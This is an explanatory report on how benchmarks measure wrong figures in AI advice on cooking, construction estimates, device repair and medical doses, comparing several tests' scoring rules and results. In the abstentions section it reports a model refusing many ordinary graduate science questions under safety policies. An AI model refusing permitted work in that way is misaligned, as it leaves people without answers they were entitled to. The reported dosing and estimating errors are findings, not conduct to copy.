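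### Setting the tolerance

One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is less than 1% too high, but the grading rules count it as partially correct because it lacks the required decimal. An answer of 28.0 is about 13% too high and counts as incorrect. Handoff-H1, the construction test, accepts any quantity within 25% of the approved figure, so it would accept both answers.

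The right tolerance depends on what the number is for. A part number has to match exactly, because the next number in the catalogue may belong to a different pump. An estimate of how much concrete to buy can be slightly too low if the buyer adds 10% for waste, although this leaves less concrete to cover waste.

A percentage tolerance also gives inconsistent results for temperatures. The usual advice is to cook chicken to 165°F, or 73.9°C. An answer of 70°C is 5.3% too low, but the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 158°F, is 4.2% too low. With a tolerance of 5%, the answer would be wrong in Celsius and right in Fahrenheit. This happens because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary, and setting the tolerance in degrees avoids the problem. The tolerance should also be smaller for answers that are too low, since chicken cooked to a few degrees below the recommended temperature may be unsafe,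 while a few extra degrees dry it out.

### Abstentions, warnings and severity

Counting abstentions as failures can make a cautious model look less knowledgeable than it is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives an extreme case from the testing company Vals AI. Claude Fable 5 refused many questions on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, under Anthropic's safety policies. The score was 93% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions in its place and 56% when refusals counted as failures, but neither score measures how often Fable 5 gave a wrong answer.

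The instructions in the prompt also affect how often a model abstains. AA-Omniscience tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. People asking for practical advice seldom add such an instruction, so a model may guess more often in an ordinary chat than on the test.

Warnings raise a similar problem. ChatGPT used to remind people who asked about voting to check with their local election office, but Norman and colleagues report that GPT-4o no longer did so in April 2025. Their definition of hallucination covers only statements without qualifying language, so dropping the reminder would raise the measured rate even if the model gave the same dates. Under a stricter rule, a wrong figure would count as a hallucination unless the warning identified that figure as doubtful or gave a range containing the true value.

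Most error rates also give every error the same weight. Suppose one model gives 20 wrong figures in 100 answers, each costing the user $2, while another gives 5, each ruining $60 worth of materials. The second model has a quarter of the error rate, but its errors cost $300 in total, compared with $40 for the first. Weighting each error by its cost would reverse the ranking, but the evaluator would then have to put a price on a burnt cake, a cracked slab and a case of food poisoning. Evaluators can avoid this by counting minor, costly and dangerous errors separately, which lets readers weigh them for themselves.

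### The denominator in AA-Omniscience

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because they have different denominators. Jackson and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, with *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, and define

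accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The current leaderboard still calculates the hallucination rate only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, or about 37% of all questions. It gave partially correct answers to the remaining 6% or did not attempt them. Subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones gives a net score of about 20.

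The next table applies the same arithmetic to other models. Jackson and colleagues reported the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in 2025. The results for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the harder version 1.1, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The last column shows the share of incorrect answers among those graded either correct or incorrect.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong when it answered |
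|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table and GPT-5.5 the highest, but when Haiku did answer, it was wrong more often than GPT-5.5. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't know. Someone who has just received a figure from a model needs the last column instead, because the model has already answered.

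The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is the number it got wrong divided by the number it got wrong or declined, which is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right, still gets 25 wrong and declines 5. Its rate rises to 25 ÷ 30, or 83%, although it has made no new errors.

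This also affects overall rankings. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of the company's general index weights AA-Omniscience accuracy at 10% and the non-hallucination rate at 5%. If the index adds the weighted percentages, the model in the example gains 2 points for its 20 new facts and loses about 1.7 for its higher hallucination rate.

The net score also has a weakness. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The most cautious of them still attempted 42% of the questions.

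A low hallucination rate limits how many questions a model can get wrong. The two Gemini 4 models with a rate of 4% were wrong on at most 4% of all questions, compared with about 12% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### What short factual questions miss

AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software, the humanities and science, and Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer. It has no category for cooking or home repair. More importantly, each question has a single short answer and includes all the context needed to find it. The question-writing agent discarded ambiguous questions, such as one about how much copper a mine would produce at a given price. Practical questions are often ambiguous in this way, and answering them well depends largely on noticing when the user has left out a necessary detail, such as the depth of a slab.

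The models also answer from memory, without tools or documents. This isolates recall, but many assistants can search for a data sheet, so their error rates in use may be lower. They may also be higher, because the test doesn't check whether a model can combine a correct fact with the user's measurements. For example, a model could recall the yield of every bag of concrete mix and still miscalculate, telling the user to order a tenth of what they need.

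A score on this kind of test is therefore most useful for comparing how readily models guess. It doesn't estimate how often a model's advice about paint, chicken or brake pads contains a wrong figure.

### How2Everything as a full example

How2Everything, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Maryland, grades whole procedures instead of single facts. It compares each procedure with one from the web, because testers can't carry out thousands of procedures to see whether they work. Chang and colleagues give filing for divorce and rewiring an electrical panel as examples of procedures that a benchmark can't test by having someone follow the steps.

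#### Building the test

Chang and colleagues collected 980,000 tutorial pages across 14 topics. GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and a list of steps from each suitable page. The researchers kept procedures with 5 to 15 steps and used GPT-4.1 to filter out those that depended on a particular brand or organization, required clicking through software, had no fixed order or involved only calculation. GPT-4.1 then made the goals more specific and listed the tools and materials in each procedure. The work cost about $5,700 and produced 351,162 procedures. The test, How2Bench, uses 500 from each topic, or 7,000 in all.

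The model being tested receives the goal, the list of materials and the number of steps in the reference procedure. It must write exactly that many steps, each a single short sentence. A second model, the model judge, compares these steps with the reference and lists any critical failures. A critical failure is an omission, an unnecessary action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or any other departure from the reference that would prevent the user from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. A different message on a gift, for example, does not count.

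The score is the share of procedures without a critical failure:

*Score* = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*g*, *R*, *S*, *Ŝ*)

Here *n* is the number of procedures, *g* is the goal, *R* is the list of materials, *S* is the reference steps and *Ŝ* is the steps the model wrote. *J* is 1 if the judge finds no critical failure and 0 otherwise, so a procedure with five dangerous errors scores the same as one whose only critical failure is a missing time.

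#### Agreement between people and judges

Annotators often disagreed about which failures were critical. In early trials, many flagged every difference from the reference, while others missed obvious failures in fluent text. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.273, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chang and colleagues then improved the training and chose the three annotators who did best on a short test, who reached an alpha of 0.593 on 200 procedures. Since the majority found a critical failure in about half of the procedures, this alpha means that two annotators disagreed, on average, on roughly one procedure in five.

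When the annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha fell to 0.307. This suggests that the annotations are poorly suited to counting wrong figures, which requires agreement on which step contains the fault.

GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the human majority on 83% of the 200 procedures. Chang and colleagues then trained How2Judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts, so that other researchers could run the test cheaply with a judge that doesn't change. How2Judge agreed with the majority on 80.5% of the procedures. The difference is five procedures, which is too few to establish that GPT-5 is the better judge. Each human annotator agreed with the other annotators 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

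#### Results

GPT-5 scored 68.0% on How2Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 46.0%. All four date from 2025, and scores rose steadily with model size and training, so current models would probably do better.

Longer procedures were harder. For GPT-5, each additional step reduced the odds of passing by about 15%, after adjusting for topic and other differences. At that rate, going from five steps to ten cuts the odds by more than half.

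The percentages depend strongly on the judge. For the same answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, How2Judge gave a score of 30%, GPT-5 gave 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 16%. But when Chang and colleagues rescored models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with four different judges, the ranking stayed the same each time, even when a judge scored its own company's model. How2Bench is therefore better for ranking models than for estimating how often their instructions fail.

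In early experiments, rewriting a procedure in more words could also raise its score, even when the rewrite added no information. The final test therefore limits each step to one short sentence, but some of the effect remains. A GPT-5 answer 10% longer relative to the reference had about 15% higher odds of passing, which would raise a score of 68% to about 71%.

#### Types of failure

Chang and colleagues looked at a small sample of the failures and grouped most of them into five types:

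- leaving out a required action
- leaving out a time, quantity, temperature or similar value
- giving a wrong value
- including an unsafe or invalid action
- contradicting an earlier step

How2Bench also reports occasional refusals, mostly from the strongest models. It shows that wrong values are among the common faults in how-to instructions, but gives no counts for any of these types of failure. About 32% of GPT-5's procedures failed, and the published results don't show how many of those contained a wrong figure, how many lacked one and how many failed for unrelated reasons.

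#### Limits

The reference procedures come from the web, and some are wrong. GPT-4.1 judged that 96.6% of them would reasonably achieve their goal, which leaves about 240 of the 7,000 in doubt. This check is weak because GPT-4.1 had also extracted and filtered the procedures. Yet the instructions to the judge describe the reference as "guaranteed to achieve the goal", so if a web page gives the wrong oven temperature, the judge may fail a model that gives the right one.

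The format also differs from a normal conversation because it sets the number of steps and limits each to one short sentence. That leaves little room for exact amounts, so the format may cause some of the missing values. The model can't ask a question or offer alternatives, and the judge counts a refusal as a critical failure, the same as a dangerous mistake.

The filters remove many of the questions that matter most for wrong specifics. They exclude questions that involve calculations, such as how many bags of concrete a slab needs, or brands, such as the part number of a particular washing machine's pump. GPT-4.1 also rewrote the reference procedures to remove optional steps and steps about what not to do. A reference might therefore lack the warning not to mix two cleaning products, and the judge would be less likely to notice if a model left it out.

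Finally, nobody carried out any of the procedures. Chang and colleagues describe the score as a substitute measure that doesn't guarantee the instructions work, and they advise against relying on it where safety is at stake.

### When can a model judge be trusted on a number?

A judge's task is easiest when the reference gives the value, the question specifies the unit and number of decimals, and the grading rules set the tolerance. The coal coke question comes close to this. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5. Even for a question like this, the judge should only find the figure in the answer, and a short program should do the comparison. Models sometimes miss a wrong unit or misjudge two quantities that are close together, and a program avoids both errors by converting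 the quantities to the same unit.

Judging is harder when a figure differs from the reference but might still work. In one example from the How2Everything judge's instructions, the reference recipe for red lentil dhal has the lentils soaked for 8 hours and steamed, while in the model's version they are soaked for 30 minutes and simmered. The instructions classify the shorter soak as a critical failure. But split red lentils soften quickly in simmering water, so 30 minutes may be enough. The judge isn't supposed to take this into account, because it is instructed to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible. That rule prevents the judge from marking answers wrong because of errors in its own knowledge, but it also makes the judge count a harmless difference in a number as an error.

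Judges can also be inconsistent about missing numbers. One How2Bench task involves copying a ring of DNA in a machine that heats and cools it, and the reference lists the temperatures, times and number of cycles. Claude Opus 4.5 told the user to run the machine with "appropriate cycling conditions", and Gemini 2.5 Pro to run a program "optimized" for the task. Neither gave any temperatures. The judge passed Claude's version and failed Gemini's, although under its instructions a vague phrase such as "appropriate value" can be a critical failure.

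The 80.5% agreement between How2Judge and human annotators doesn't measure how well the judge handles numbers. The figure combines every kind of failure, and Chang and colleagues had excluded procedures that required specialist knowledge, so the annotators are unlikely to have assessed many torque settings or medicine doses. The annotators and the judge also worked from the same reference, so they could agree and both be wrong.

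An evaluator can test a judge on numbers directly by taking answers known to be correct and changing one figure in some of them. The changes should include errors just outside the tolerance, slips by a factor of ten and correct numbers with the wrong unit. Suppose the judge catches a share *d* of the altered figures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the unaltered ones. If it then flags a share *r* of a model's figures, the true error rate *e* follows from

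*r* = *de* + *f*(1 − *e*), so *e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

If a judge flags 80% of wrong figures (*d* = 0.8) and 5% of correct ones (*f* = 0.05), and it flags 12.5% of all figures, the true error rate is 10%. If only 2% of the figures are wrong, it flags 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. The judge may therefore be good enough to compare two models with high error rates but useless for measuring a model with a low one.

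The correction works only if *d* and *f* are the same for the model being tested as for the answers used to check the judge, and they may not be. How2Judge wrongly passed about 20% of the procedures in which the human majority had found a critical failure. If that rate held for every model, even one that never wrote a usable procedure would score about 20%. But an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters scored 6%, presumably because its failures were easier to spot. Stronger models' errors are probably harder to spot, so an evaluator should check the judge on answers from the model being tested.

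## How often is advice wrong in repair, construction and medicine?

Published tests of practical advice find serious faults in 3% to more than 50% of cases, but most of these tests count wrong figures together with other faults. In device repair and medical consultations, the faults are mostly missing steps, missing warnings and poor decisions. Wrong figures make up a much larger share of the faults when the answer is a quantity, such as the number of wall studs in a house or the daily dose of an antibiotic.

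### Repairing phones, computers and storage drives

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 991 questions posted on Reddit. Of these, 350 concerned lost data, 335 phones and 306 computers. A technician with more than ten years' experience wrote a reference answer to each question, drawing on the most popular Reddit comments. A second technician checked the answers and revised 31. The researchers also translated the questions into Bangla (Bengali).

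Three of the models were commercial (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6) and three were open (DeepSeek 3.2, Qwen 3.6 and Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-5.4 mini graded their answers, giving 1 to 5 points each for correctness (*C*), completeness (*M*) and practicality (*P*), and 1 or 0 for safety (*S*). It saw the technician's answer only when it graded correctness. The overall score is

(*C*/5 + *M*/5 + *P*/5 + *S*) ÷ 4

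An answer with 3 points on each of the five-point scales scores 0.70 if the judge considers it safe and 0.45 if not. Even the worst possible answer scores 0.15, so the overall score is not the share of correct answers.

GPT-5.4 did best overall in both languages, and its highest score was 0.84 for English questions about data recovery. Phone repair had the lowest scores in nearly every setting. The table shows the average correctness grade for phone repair across 20 types of phone problem.

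| Model | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.95 | 2.67 |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.69 | 2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.33 | 1.96 |

A grade of 3 means the answer is partly accurate but misses important technical points, and even the best model scored only slightly above that. GPT-5.4's completeness grades for the same English questions averaged about 4.4. Its answers may have covered most of the necessary steps but got some of them wrong. The judge may also have graded more leniently when it had no technician's answer to compare with.

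The safety grades varied much more. Each answer gets 1 or 0, so the average is the share of answers the judge considered safe. On computer repair, GPT-5.4 averaged 88% in English and 76% in Bangla. On phone repair, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all averaged below 25% in both languages.

Rahman and colleagues found that Claude's unsafe answers mostly had weak or missing warnings, for example about damaged batteries, liquid inside the device or repairs that involve opening it. The three-quarters figure for phone answers therefore doesn't measure how many contained a dangerous instruction. The prompt had told the models to answer in one concise paragraph, which left little room for warnings, and to work with the information given, which discouraged them from asking what phone the user had.

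GPT-5.4's low-scoring answers mainly had problems with diagnosis and priorities. For lost data, the model sometimes suggested running a disk repair program before copying the drive, which could destroy the files the user wanted to save. For phones, it overlooked electrical tests that would have located a fault on the circuit board. For computers, it gave long lists of commands without identifying the most useful next step.

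Some of the missing knowledge may never have been public. The models repeatedly had trouble with questions about Apple's Face ID, and Rahman and colleagues point out that repairing it depends on Apple's own diagnostic software, calibration procedures and documentation.

The grades don't separate wrong figures from these other faults. A wrong voltage would lower an answer's correctness grade, but so would a wrong diagnosis. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often specifics were wrong, though the faults the researchers describe suggest that wrong specifics were a minor part of the problem.

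The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, is another weakness because it comes from the same company as the winning model. The researchers acknowledge that grading by human experts would have been a useful check. In How2Bench, changing the judge altered the scores considerably but not the ranking, so GPT-5.4's lead is probably more reliable than the scores.

### Building to a specification in Minecraft

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cube-shaped blocks. Its 723 tasks fall into 17 categories, including walls, multi-storey buildings and arch bridges. An academic in construction engineering designed the types of task, and the researchers varied the dimensions, materials and wording. The model receives a written instruction, plans the work and writes code that places the blocks.

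A program grades the result, which avoids the problems of a model judge. It records the position and material of every block and applies fixed rules:

- **Material:** The program counts the blocks of each type, sometimes only in one part of the structure. If the instruction asks for stone pillars, it can check the blocks at the corners.
- **Shape:** It groups neighbouring blocks to count rooms or find the supports of a bridge. To test for an arch, it checks whether the surface curves above or below a straight line between any two of its points.
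- **Size:** It compares the highest and lowest coordinates in each direction with the dimensions in the instruction.
- **Support:** Every block must connect to the ground through other blocks.
- **Order:** The model must build foundations before columns, columns before walls, and walls before the roof.

A structure counts as a success only if it meets all of these requirements that apply to the task. The table shows how often three of the models met them.

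| Requirement | Tasks that include it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 455 | 69% | 90% | 65% |
| Shape | 563 | 20% | 38% | 32% |
| Size | 369 | 39% | 77% | 53% |
| Support | 723 | 53% | 68% | 92% |
| All that apply | 723 | 27% | 40% | 38% |

(The published scores for building order are inconsistent. GPT-5 mini has 98% in one table and 69% in another, so they are left out here.)

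The fourth model, Llama 4, completed only three tasks. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering succeeded on about 90% of a sample of 25 tasks. That sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The program also calculates how evenly a structure spreads its load, although this doesn't affect the success rate. It divides the highest stress in a good human design by the highest stress in the model's design and caps the score at 1. In one task, the model had to support a flat roof on five columns. An older Claude model used the right number of columns but put the central one against another, which raised the peak stress from about 60 to 140 megapascals and gave a score of about 0.43.

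Size errors are the closest to wrong specifics. GPT-5 mini made them in 23% of the tasks with a size requirement and failed 62% of those with a shape requirement. Even size errors differ from a made-up coverage rate, because the instruction usually stated the dimension and the model only had to follow it. Mistakes in the code that places the blocks could also make a wall the wrong length.

The models did well on one problem about amounts of material, which was to build the largest possible one-room cabin from 56 wooden planks. The best answer is a hollow cube four blocks wide, which needs 4³ − 2³ = 56 blocks. The models often found this solution, but none of the human participants did. The models seem to have been better at calculating how much material a simple shape needs than at building it.

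Small changes in wording sometimes affected scores too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got materials and shapes right more often when the instruction used "construct" instead of "build" or "create", but replacing technical terms with simpler explanations did not raise scores. Removing a request to be brief from the models' standing instructions also changed some scores substantially. The 40% success rate therefore depends on the particular instructions and software used, as well as on the model.

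A Minecraft test can show whether a model keeps to a stated size or count through a long series of steps, without wasting materials or endangering anyone. It doesn't test whether the model can work out what a builder needs to buy, because Minecraft has no bags with different yields, boards to cut to length or walls that absorb paint. A model could therefore build every structure correctly and still give the wrong number of bags for a patio.

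### Estimating materials for real houses

*Handoff-H1*, the test mentioned earlier for its 25% tolerance, comes much closer to real estimating. The model gets plans for ten houses and has to estimate the main materials in nine trades, including concrete, framing, roofing and plumbing. The approved estimates contain 1,348 scored items. The plans don't list the quantities, so the model has to work them out from measurements and building conventions. For example, the number of wall studs depends on a standard 16-inch spacing that the drawings don't mention.

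The published results give the share of items each model found and, of those items, the share with a quantity within 25% of the approved figure. Multiplying the two shares gives the approximate split in the table.

| Estimator | Found, quantity within 25% | Found, quantity further off | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 35% | 33% |
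| Professional estimators | 58% | 8% | 34% |
| Handoff's own system | 68% | 18% | 14% |

Wrong quantities were a bigger problem for Claude Fable 5 than missing items. The professionals, by contrast, left out about a third of the items but usually measured the rest well. Fable listed more of the materials than they did, but far fewer of its amounts were reliable.

Some items in the last column also involve wrong specifics. If a model lists 5/8-inch drywall where the approved estimate has 1/2-inch, the judge finds no match and treats the item as missing. On the other hand, a 25% tolerance is strict for small counts. A model that misses one of three doors is a third too low.

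Fable 5 scored 90 out of 100 for plumbing but only 54 for framing and 52 for drywall, on a combined score that gives more weight to quantities than to finding the items. Plumbing mostly involves counting sinks, toilets and other fixtures on the drawings, while framing and drywall require the model to work out lengths and areas and then apply conventions that the plans leave out.

Handoff, which designed the test, sells the system that ranked first. Its experts reviewed and corrected the reference estimates, and GPT-5.5 matched the models' items to those estimates. The company had the opportunity and an incentive to design a test that suited its product. This is a good reason to doubt that the system outperformed the professionals, but it matters less for the finding that general-purpose models get so many quantities wrong.

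The approved quantities are also less certain than the yield on a label. *Handoff-H1* notes that a professional who remeasures the same job often gets a result that differs by up to 10%. Estimators also disagree about how to measure some items, such as whether to include the thickness of an adjoining wall. This helps explain why the professionals' own quantities fell outside the 25% range for 12% of the items they found.

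Handoff's researchers also tested Bluebeam Max, a Claude-based assistant for construction documents. When they asked it for a full list of materials, it either declined or asked for the measurements it lacked. They left it out of the ranking because it isn't designed to do the whole estimate alone, so the results don't show how many wrong quantities declining or asking would prevent.

Reading the drawings is the hardest part of this test, and a homeowner who already knows a slab's dimensions doesn't have to do it. *CEQuest* includes simpler questions like that homeowner's. GPT-4.1 answered 75% of its 164 questions correctly, while four open models got 62% to 65%. But these scores also cover general knowledge and reading drawings, and more than a third of the questions are true-or-false, so guessing would earn a fair number of points. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

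### Medical consultations

The largest of the medical tests uses questions that doctors ask specialists, rather than questions from patients. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from written consultations at Stanford's hospital system, ten in each of ten specialties. They also made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. The results here come from the paper's 2026 version, which covers 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical tools that search medical literature.

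For each case, the researchers listed many actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered the possible harm severe.

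Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. The four clinical search tools had the lowest rates. For comparison, recommending nothing would have led to a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Advice can be severely wrong because of the action it recommends, even if its figures are right. In one example, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a cautious second infusion at a slower rate, but it was a mistake to give her another infusion at any speed.

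An answer that recommends the right drug with the wrong dose or duration gets half credit, but so do other partly correct recommendations, so the scores don't separate wrong doses from other faults. The rate of severe errors therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model gets a dose wrong.

The high share of omissions partly reflects the scoring. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the strict automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might reasonably consider outside the question. The grader used Google's Gemini models, but its verdicts agreed with the physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

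*IatroBench* (2026) also found that omissions caused more harm than bad recommendations. GPT-5.2's average harm score was 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad recommendations. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst omission score, at 2.28, and scored 0.60 for bad recommendations. All six models tested scored higher for omissions, but the size of the gap varied widely, and a Claude model did the grading.

Chatbots seem to make fewer errors in general explanations. In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, experts graded answers to 33 questions that parents might ask before a child's operation. Each chatbot answered more than 90% of them accurately. Nine of the 165 answers contained a hallucination, with between zero and three such answers from each chatbot. Thirty-three questions are too few to rank the five chatbots, but the error rates were much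 lower than those for difficult doses.

### Doses and medical calculations

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, graded the antibiotic doses that six chatbots gave for three invented patients with failing kidneys: a young woman, an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis and a toddler on high-intensity dialysis. Dosing is difficult in such cases because both the kidneys and the dialysis machine affect how quickly the drug leaves the body. Between July and September 2025, six researchers each put all three cases to every chatbot, which gave 18 first answers per chatbot.

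The researchers had agreed on suitable doses beforehand from published studies and their own clinical experience. An answer earned full credit if it matched the dose, the interval and the infusion time, and partial credit if only the total daily dose matched. It earned nothing if the daily total was different or the chatbot gave no dose. The researchers also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals use.

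To measure consistency, each researcher gave one chatbot the same cases three times. In the table, a variation of 100% means that the highest daily dose was twice the lowest.

| Chatbot | Agreement with the researchers | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose | Answers admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% | 1 of 18 |
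| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% | 6 of 18 |

Nearly all of the failures measured here were wrong specifics, apart from the few cases in which a chatbot gave no dose. In the most extreme case, the highest daily dose was 11 times the lowest (a variation of 1,000%), so at least one answer was wrong whatever the reference dose. ChatGPT's doses varied the most on average, yet none of its answers included a statement of uncertainty about its ability to answer.

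Claude's reply about the toddler contained two errors. It recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for a 10 kg child, far below the researchers' reference range of 800 to 1,200 mg. It then converted its dose to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct figure of 1.3 to 1.7. The reply also contained correct equations, which could have made the result look more reliable than it was.

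Copilot twice wrongly recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine. Hambrick and colleagues warn that too much cefepime can damage the nervous system, while too little of an antibiotic can leave an infection untreated.

The study gives strong evidence that these chatbots could be inconsistent, but weak evidence of how often they would get an ordinary dose wrong. It tested only three cases, chosen for their difficulty, and experts often recommend a range. The results also depend on the reference used, since Claude agreed with the researchers' doses 69% of the time but with Lexicomp only 28%. Most of the researchers used free versions of the chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paid versions might have done better.

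#### Common painkillers

Questions about ordinary painkillers are closer to what most people ask. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 230 questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people used US product labels to classify each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or unclear, and they agreed on 222 of the questions. The researchers then asked eight models for a decision on each question five times and used each model's most common answer.

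Accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%, where answering "no" to everything would have scored 50%. Accuracy doesn't show an important difference between the models, so the table gives five models' answers for the 114 prohibited doses.

| Model | Rejected | Approved | Called unclear or had no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 55 | 17 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57 | 26 | 31 |
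| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 55 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 34 | 69 | 11 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra had almost the same overall accuracy, about 54% and 55%, and rejected almost the same number of prohibited doses. But GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses as GPT-5.6-terra. Calling a prohibited dose unclear is also an error, but it is much less likely to lead someone to take the dose.

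These errors are wrong decisions, and a wrong figure is only one possible cause. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because it checked the 4,000 mg total against a daily limit but didn't check each dose against the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

Kousar and colleagues repeated the test with the limits in the prompt to check whether incorrect recall of the limits explained the errors. All eight models became more accurate, but the median improvement was only 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose by 12 points to 67%, but it approved the same share of prohibited doses as before. Six of the models also became worse at recognizing when a question lacked necessary information. Incorrect recall therefore explains only part of the failure, and the rest comes from applying the limits badly or misjudging whether the question contains enough information.

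Labels vary by country and product. The benchmark uses the US label's limit for Extra Strength Tylenol, 3,000 mg in 24 hours, but British packs of 500 mg paracetamol tablets allow 4,000 mg. It could therefore mark an answer that is right for a British pack as wrong. The sample is also weighted towards small or old models, and the 230 questions don't reflect how often people ask about each situation.

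#### Calculations and prescriptions

Medical calculations combine a remembered formula with arithmetic, as do estimates of how much material a job needs. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can turn details about a patient into a risk score or an adjusted dose. According to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), the best model on one public leaderboard got only 34.8% right when it had to answer directly.

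That result is weaker evidence of models' errors than it seems. The audit found more than 20 mistakes in the benchmark's own calculators, including wrong numbers in a formula for kidney function, and several affected the reference answers. According to the audit, the test is hard mainly because models must recall exact formulas and do the arithmetic without help. An assistant with a medical calculator would face a different task.

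*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested how well GPT-5, GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini could check 60 prescriptions for children for errors in the dose or choice of drug. Their accuracy ranged from 53% to 93%. All four were right in both of the test's languages on only 23 prescriptions, so a second chatbot would often have disagreed with the first. The test doesn't show how often the models would write a wrong dose themselves, and its overall accuracy figures combine dose errors with unsuitable drugs.

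### Comparing the results

These percentages don't show whether advice is more dangerous in repair, construction or medicine. Claude Fable 5 gave a quantity that was more than 25% off for about 36% of all items in the house plans. In the kidney cases, an average of about 37% of the chatbots' doses didn't match the researchers'. The figures are similar, but the medical test required the daily total to match and covered only three difficult patients. Some of the doses counted as wrong would have passed with a 25% tolerance, though probably not most of those that doubled or tripled between attempts.

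The balance between wrong figures and omissions also depends on the question. A medical consultation can call for a dozen actions, so an answer can easily leave one out. A request for a daily dose calls for one main figure, which a model can only get right, get wrong or decline to give. This may explain much of the difference between Wu and colleagues' results and those of Hambrick and colleagues, even though both tests concern medicine.

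The cooking scores in How2Bench mix different kinds of error in the same way, so they can't show how often models give wrong or unsafe oven temperatures.

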